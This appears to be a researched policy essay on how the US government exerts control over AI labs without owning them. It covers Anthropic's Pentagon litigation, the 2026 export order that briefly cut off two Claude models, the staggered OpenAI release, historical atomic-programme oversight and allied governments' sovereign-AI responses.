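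Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and blocked the wider government ban. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges thought the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict outweighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

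In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and exceeded the law it relied on. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. They were left arguing that they could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its criticism in the press. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

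The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two to one on 25 September, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk whatever its motives, if it can manipulate a product so that the product stops working. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its speech.

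Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a company openly enforcing its contract. In her view, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Both rulings can stand for now because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run, but Lin's ruling forbids the broader ban and boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the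 case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because an army that relies on a model in combat needs to know that the supplier will not object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. That uncertainty justifies choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

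If the September ruling survives, the government may have less need to own labs. A company that earns much of its money from federal contracts could lose that income by refusing a demand, so the threat of exclusion would give officials some of an owner's power without the government having to buy the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what they may do. The threat is weaker against a company with plenty of private customers. Anthropic kept its two limits, lost the Pentagon's business and still raised record sums from investors in November.

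### What an owned lab could not have refused

If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth or the president could have ordered the lab's director to remove both limits and dismissed a director who refused. The lab could not have sued for retaliation, because a government agency has no free-speech rights against the government. Its employees would also have had little protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not cover what public employees say as part of their official duties.

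Employees could still have refused an unlawful order. But the Pentagon asked for lawful uses, and both of Anthropic's limits covered uses that might be lawful. For instance, police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. An official who thought the law had not kept up with AI could object or resign, but would have no right to stop the programme.

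Anthropic's refusal had a limited effect because a government with several labs to choose from needs only one that agrees. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. The refusal did force officials to make their demand in public and defend it before judges, which is how outsiders know so much about the dispute. Inside a state project, the same disagreement would probably have stayed in classified meetings.

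### Owner, regulator, customer and prosecutor

If a state-owned model leaked thousands of people's medical records, the government as owner would want to protect its programme's reputation, but as regulator it might have to suspend the model. The Pentagon, as a customer, would want to keep the model running. The Justice Department might need to investigate, but it also defends federal agencies in court. The president could pressure all of these officials and might have promised voters that the programme would succeed.

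Even if the president does nothing, state governments can enforce their own laws against a private lab, and people it injures can sue. Both would be harder with a federal lab. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities, including a nuclear plant, get state pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly agreed to it. California's AI safety rules would probably not bind a federal lab for the same reason. People can sue the federal government for negligence, but generally not over its policy judgements.

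The government's roles as owner and prosecutor would also conflict if it owned one lab and left the others private. Prosecutors deciding whether to bring an antitrust case against Google would know that a conviction or a large penalty could help the government's lab, so even an honest decision would look suspicious.

Congress could reduce these conflicts by consenting to state regulation, letting injured people sue, and giving safety decisions to an independent commission. But a commission's independence is less secure than it used to be. The Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

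### The democratic case for public ownership

Private ownership concentrates power too. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. One businessman had a say in a military operation because he owned the network. The Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* warns that labs with strategic AI could gain a similar "private sovereignty" over national security, though it recommends partnership with the state rather than a takeover.

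In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership of the labs and attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It is hard to see why a company should have a leading part in deciding how much harm it may risk. Ackerman also points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but keeps working there. Because outsiders can't see inside the labs, they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to help sell shares.

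In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls nationalisation a "sovereignty question" and wants to pay the owners nothing, which the Fifth Amendment would not allow. The democratic argument does not depend on confiscation, though. People should be able to remove whoever controls a technology that might put millions of them out of work or even kill them. Voters can't remove Sam Altman, and OpenAI's board could not do it for long. It dismissed him in November 2023 for not being consistently candid, then took him back within days after staff and investors revolted.

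Public ownership would also change the law governing a lab. A private company may generally ban customers for their political opinions, and the First Amendment does not stop it. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, must respect free speech because the government created and controls it. A government-controlled AI lab would probably have to do the same. Congress could also require the lab to publish its accounts, open its records to public requests and admit federal auditors. These would be substantial gains, particularly for people who now depend on a company's goodwill.

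A government could get some of these gains without taking over a lab. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, calls for the government to build data centres, train models and hire its own experts while private companies continue to operate. It also calls for regulating private AI like a public utility, to protect competition and prevent abuses of power. Experts who had built a model themselves would be better at judging what a company was trying to sell the government, and officials could use the public system if a supplier refused them.

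This plan is better for the balance of power than a merger because nobody gets a monopoly, but at Anthropic's rate of spending on compute, a public lab that kept up with the frontier might cost more than NASA. A cheaper public model, a year or so behind the best, would still be useful for benefits offices, courts and schools. The government would still depend largely on private labs for cyber defence, where having the most capable model matters most.

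Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer objects to nearly every form of public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Like the critics at the Cato Institute, he expects officials to favour some companies for political reasons, and he thinks they would also choose between technical approaches. He also fears for free speech, and would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulations.

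His worry about speech is the most serious. Schneier and Sanders hope that a nationalised lab would align its models with democratic values, but an administration would have to decide what those values were. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A government that owned the lab could apply such a standard to the model everyone used. The courts might not stop it, because the First Amendment lets the government favour its own opinions in its own speech. A state lab might therefore have to serve its critics but could still give them slanted answers.

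Thierer is less convincing when he treats small public stakes and full public ownership as versions of the same mistake. Non-voting shares would give officials no say over a model's outputs. Private ownership does not prevent political interference, since the administration punished Anthropic without owning any of it. Competition may also do little for people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

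Elections are a weak check on a secret programme. Voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and they cannot judge a model or a surveillance system they have never heard of. The democratic case for state ownership therefore depends heavily on whether Congress and the courts can examine secret programmes.

### How Congress oversaw the atomic programme

Congress faced this problem during the atomic monopoly that followed the Second World War. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run the programme. Scientists campaigned against it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put a commission of five civilians in charge. The president appointed the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep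 the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secret work.

The committee was unusually powerful because it handled atomic legislation for both chambers. Its members could learn about a problem in a secret briefing, draft a law to deal with it and guide the bill through Congress. They also had expert staff, and from the 1950s they increasingly controlled the commission's spending.

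The committee's best work came after a visit to NATO bases in late 1960. Members found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a single young American soldier. They reported to President John F. Kennedy that the United States did not have proper control of its own weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, so nobody could arm them without a code. Military commanders had been reluctant to accept such locks, and officials might have left the problem alone without pressure from Congress.

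An AI project could use similar locks. For example, its computers could require a digital key from a court before running a model on Americans' private data. That would be stronger than a written rule, as long as the project's leaders could not copy the model's weights to other computers.

Congressional oversight was much less effective when the committee shared the programme's goals. Its members generally favoured more bombs and more reactors, and several represented states with large nuclear sites. Secrecy also meant few people outside the committee could challenge it. Congress took away the committee's legislative power in 1977 and soon abolished it.

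The courts had trouble getting reliable evidence. After nuclear tests in Nevada in 1953, thousands of sheep died in the region. Ranchers sued but lost in 1956 after government experts denied that fallout had killed the sheep. In 1982 the same judge concluded that the government had deceived him, although an appeals court overturned that finding. The Atomic Energy Commission had run the tests, judged their safety and supplied much of the evidence, so the ranchers had little chance of proving their case.

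Some secrecy had nothing to do with national security. Between 1945 and 1947, government-funded doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, nearly all without their informed consent. An Atomic Energy Commission memo of April 1947 told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The patients' names and the full story became public only in the 1990s.

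Oversight could even be used against a critic. In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left his job as the joint committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission held a closed hearing and withdrew his security clearance in 1954, which ended his influence on policy. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department cancelled that decision because the process had been unfair.

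The 1946 act denied the generals control of the bomb mainly by giving it to the president. Congress oversaw how the government built nuclear weapons but did not get a vote on using them, and an American president can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. A law that put civilians in charge of a national AI project could leave the president with the same freedom. To prevent that, Congress would have to set legal limits on how the models are used, and give courts and its own staff enough access to detect violations.

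## How a decision at home cuts off users abroad

Foreigners who use American AI models have much less recourse against US government controls than Americans, who can vote, sue or lobby Congress. They can also lose access with little notice, as happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. The company switched the models off for every customer, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days, and the government gained more say over Anthropic's future releases without buying shares or paying compensation.

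### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that find and fix software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several senior officials then held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico story cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).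 A White House official called export controls a "last resort after begging them for hours", Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

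Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. American export controls mostly work through published lists of goods and technologies, which apply to every exporter. With such a letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something its competitors may export without one. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said that this letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

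Lutnick cited two legal provisions. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went far beyond those countries and applied equally to all foreigners, regardless of nationality or occupation. The law firm Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

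### Why Americans lost access too

Under American export law, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". If an engineer in California hands restricted designs to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as sending them to India. The rule applies to people on work and student visas but not to permanent residents. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including members of Anthropic's staff, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models.

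Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, so blocking foreign countries would have left foreigners in Boston or Seattle connected. Many people also use Claude through another company's software. If a bank's internal tool passes employees' questions to Fable 5, Anthropic cannot tell whether those employees are American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns businesses that they may have to control such indirect access themselves.

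Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately. Its older models stayed available. Lutnick had not formally required a complete shutdown, but officials had asked for roughly that for Fable 5 by phone.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Exporting software has usually meant sending someone a copy or revealing its source code. A Fable 5 user gets neither, because the weights stay on a server that receives questions and returns answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department itself said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown points out that the bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

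The government's most plausible reply is that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer of technology if users can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Distillation means asking a model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

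Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent. The next lab to receive such a letter will have little more legal guidance than Anthropic had.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable for a few more days. During that time, foreign employees of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, but most Americans could use neither model.

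Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing on others |

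In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters story carried by DW. Anthropic says it also promised officials earlier access, before release, to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It says it also offered staff to help with testing, computing capacity for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

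Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter stops more harmless coding requests as well, so a negotiation in Washington made the product slightly more restrictive for users in every country.

According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second condition could cover almost anything, including events outside Anthropic's control.

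### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar restrictions without an order. In late June two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

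OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. It gave officials the names of proposed customers and they responded with feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this arrangement should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. After more government testing, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. Foreign customers kept the tools they were already using but had to wait about two weeks for the new model.

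The White House denied that it had approved OpenAI's release. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was formally correct, since the June executive order created only a voluntary scheme. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's best models off the market. Fear of the same treatment was probably not OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, because it had begun discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic order.

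Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". A formal licensing law would at least set out criteria and a right of appeal, but OpenAI had neither. A foreign customer that officials objected to might never have found out why it was left waiting.

### What users abroad lost

Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, then added, "Not any more." The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built the model into their work. That seems unlikely to be true of most users, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Most were probably running trials and could go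 back to an older Claude model. The damage would have been much worse if the order had come a year after release.

The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They included health, power, water and communications organisations. Some may still have been waiting for access, since Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes a planned expansion to 150 more organisations. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

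### What allied politicians said

Most of the politicians who reacted were more concerned about their own countries' dependence than about the suspected safeguard weakness. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Former prime minister Édouard Philippe made a similar point about infrastructure that others control. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan treated the order as a defence problem because the best models are now used in drones and cyber security, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

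President Emmanuel Macron of France threatened that Europeans would not buy models if someone could "flip the switch" overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", he said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but he thought it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards. At the G7 summit, he compared the danger of relying on one AI provider to the 2008 financial crisis.

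EU leaders responded in different tones. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the G7 that both sides would benefit if Europe used the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. The order strengthened the Commission's case for a package of laws it had already proposed, on 3 June, to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

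### The British request and the trusted-partner talks

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance". American officials suggested that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Britain, one of America's closest allies, got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else.

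The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of giving "trusted partners" access. These partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approves companies one at a time, it can give a British bank access while refusing it to the British government's AI testers.

Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. But in their joint statement on frontier AI, the G7 leaders only asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study its economic effects. On 26 June Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list made up entirely of American organisations. On 1 July the EU was still trying to get Mythos through Project Glasswing and was using a specialised OpenAI model in the meantime.

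Allies' access remained uncertain after the controls ended. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes another exclusion in September, of an organisation whose job is to find dangerous flaws before the public does.

### The Snowden comparison

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting foreigners' communications from American internet companies. Early reports wrongly said the NSA was tapping directly into the companies' servers. President Barack Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that PRISM did not apply to US citizens, but this alarmed people in other countries.

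Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, thinks the Anthropic order repeats an earlier mistake, because Washington again separated Americans from foreigners and treated allies like adversaries. In the earlier case, Kerry remembers pushing a White House focused entirely on security to consider the damage to American business. Foreign customers looked for European suppliers and data centres, and German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The Obama administration later declassified a good deal of information and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

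The comparison is useful, though the two problems differ. The Snowden documents made foreigners worry that Americans could read their data, and keeping the data in Europe at least partly addressed that. After the 2026 order, they worried that they could lose access to a service, and a European data centre is little help with that if an American company controls the model running in it.

The years since 2013 also suggest that angry customers will not leave soon. The EU still gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to figures Nolan cites. Europeans have distrusted American technology for 13 years but are still far from independent of it, mainly because the alternatives have been worse or more expensive. Macron's threat not to buy American models will be credible only if Europeans have something else to buy.

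### The security case and the objections

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear was reasonable. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. If those safeguards had failed badly, foreign intelligence services could have used the model before anyone repaired them. Unlike a short shutdown, a successful attack on a power grid may be irreversible.

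Anthropic replied that the failure was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including a freely downloadable Chinese one, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is awkward for the department if true. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the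 matter with the White House.

Even if the danger was serious, a ban based on nationality was a strange way to address it. An American criminal could exploit the same weakness, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was weaker still. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used it, and they already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. Officials may have worried about theft from those partners, but Lutnick did not say so in the letter.

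Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and more than 170 by 19 June, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. These claims are in slight tension, because defenders lost less than the letter implies if other models are nearly as good. If they did lose a great deal, the models could probably help attackers a great deal too.

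The objections to the procedure are harder to answer. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had followed the consultation process the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. A government can act first in an emergency and explain itself afterwards, but this one could have limited the order to a few days, or exempted allied governments' testers, without losing much security. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes leaves everyone less prepared for a cross-border crisis.

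### Control without ownership

Anthropic's private ownership made no difference to a hospital in Manchester in June. The American government could stop the company from serving foreigners because it was American. Governments abroad that worry about losing access therefore have little reason to wait to see whether Washington nationalises its labs.

The order let the US government decide who could use two of Anthropic's models, but gave it no control over the company's research, revenue or next training run. Chatham House points out that restricting a model at release doesn't slow the development of the next one. The government would need a different law or a much larger role in the company to slow development.

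Private ownership may have helped to shorten the order. Anthropic published the news the same day, disputed the evidence and sent engineers to Washington over the weekend. It badly needed its products back on sale because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government said it lifted the controls after 18 days because Anthropic had made commitments and reduced the risk. If so, the order ended because it had achieved its aim, and its short life does not prove that private ownership protected foreign users.

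Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. About a week earlier, the White House had said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. A lab could still challenge the government in court, and might well win, but it would have to keep its best model away from foreign customers while it waited for a ruling.

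If the government owned the lab, it would not need export law to cut off foreigners, because it could tell the lab's managers to stop serving them. Officials might hesitate because the Treasury would lose foreign customers' fees and some of those customers could sue for breach of contract.

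## How allied and other governments respond

Most governments that depend on American AI cannot replace it. Since the June 2026 cut-off, they have made more statements than binding commitments. Their main options are to build a national model, pool resources, bargain with something the United States needs, adopt open-weight models, and align closely with Washington. Running an open-weight model on a country's own computers is the cheapest protection against another cut-off, but it would not match the best American models. A country that needs those must also give Washington a reason to keep supplying them.

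Middle powers have the most options. These are states other than the US and China with enough wealth, technology or position to influence AI. Many of them want sovereign AI, meaning models, data and compute they can rely on without another state's permission.

### Statements, money and commitments since June

Canada has taken some of the clearest steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What kind of step it is |
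|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders discuss access for "trusted partners" | Talks |
| 29 October | Canada promises up to C$1.6 billion for shares in the AI company Cohere | Money, paid in stages |
| 30 October | Canada joins the European supercomputing programme | Formal membership |
| 30 October | Canada and the EU finish negotiating a digital trade agreement | Binding once both sides approve it |
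| 30 October | Canada and the EU launch the Alliance for the Future | Political statement |
| 3 November | Canada's AI minister concludes a visit to Berlin | Talks |

The Alliance for the Future between Canada and the European Union is so far mostly a plan to cooperate. It covers trade, digital technology, raw materials, energy, finance and security (Xinhua, *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"*, 2026). On AI, Canada and the EU promise in their *Joint Statement* (2026) to work together on cloud services, compute, data and models. Canada still has to negotiate its entry into the EU's next big research programme (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). Minister Solomon's visit to Berlin also focused on AI sovereignty and European partnerships (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister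 Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026).

Membership of the supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, is more concrete. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, reports that the network has 14 supercomputers and that Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called this "access to a compute power no one can build alone". But JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which scientists across Europe share, while a frontier lab may use 100,000 or more. Membership will help Canadian research a good deal, but it won't produce a rival to Claude or GPT.

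Most of the larger programmes abroad began before June, so they are poor evidence of how governments reacted to the cut-off. For example, the EU announced its InvestAI fund in early 2025, and Britain started investing through its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026.

### Building a national model

A country that wants its own frontier model faces costs that rise every year. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), reports that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020. On that trend, one run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3–5 billion to build, and its power supply can take years to set up.

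The cost of matching an older model falls quickly, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If a model takes $1 billion of compute to train today, a country that waited two years could match it for about $125 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. That may be good enough for a tax office, but a power company would still be vulnerable to hackers using this year's model.

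Canada is investing in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The government's stake is worth about US$1.14 billion (Chang, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, 2026), an amount Anthropic spends on compute in about ten days. Cohere says the whole funding round could reach $7 billion (Potter, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*, 2026), which is still less than Anthropic spends on compute in three months.

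Cohere can be useful without matching Anthropic, because many of its customers mainly want control over their data. The investment is a reasonable way to keep a good supplier Canadian, but it would be a poor way to replace frontier models.

Britain has similarly limited aims. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and a £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a national supercomputer due that year. A group of British companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, with release planned for late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government does not claim in official documents that its spending will bring Britain level with the frontier.

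Japan is paying for selected domestic models and compute as a fallback while still buying from abroad. India supports companies such as Sarvam, which trains models in Indian languages for uses including health and education. Such models are probably the best case for a national model, since American labs have less reason to serve those languages well and the models cost far less than frontier ones.

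The main weakness of national models is that they still depend on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that trains its own model may still be unable to buy more Nvidia chips unless the US Commerce Department approves the export.

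There is also a case against trying to remove every such dependency. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. Frazier expects strong sovereignty to pull money towards military uses and away from health or climate research. That worry is plausible for a national frontier programme but applies much less to a language model for Indian schools.

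### Pooling resources

Middle powers that can't afford to develop frontier AI alone might manage it together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI individually, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. Spread over the G7 countries other than the United States, that is about 0.6% of their combined national income each year, a larger share than the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. These governments could afford it, but they would have to treat AI as at least as urgent as those projects, which none of them has done so far.

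The estimate could also be too low. The allies would spend $125 billion a year, slightly less than it now costs to run OpenAI and Anthropic together, and their costs are still rising. The allies would start without the labs' staff or unpublished methods.

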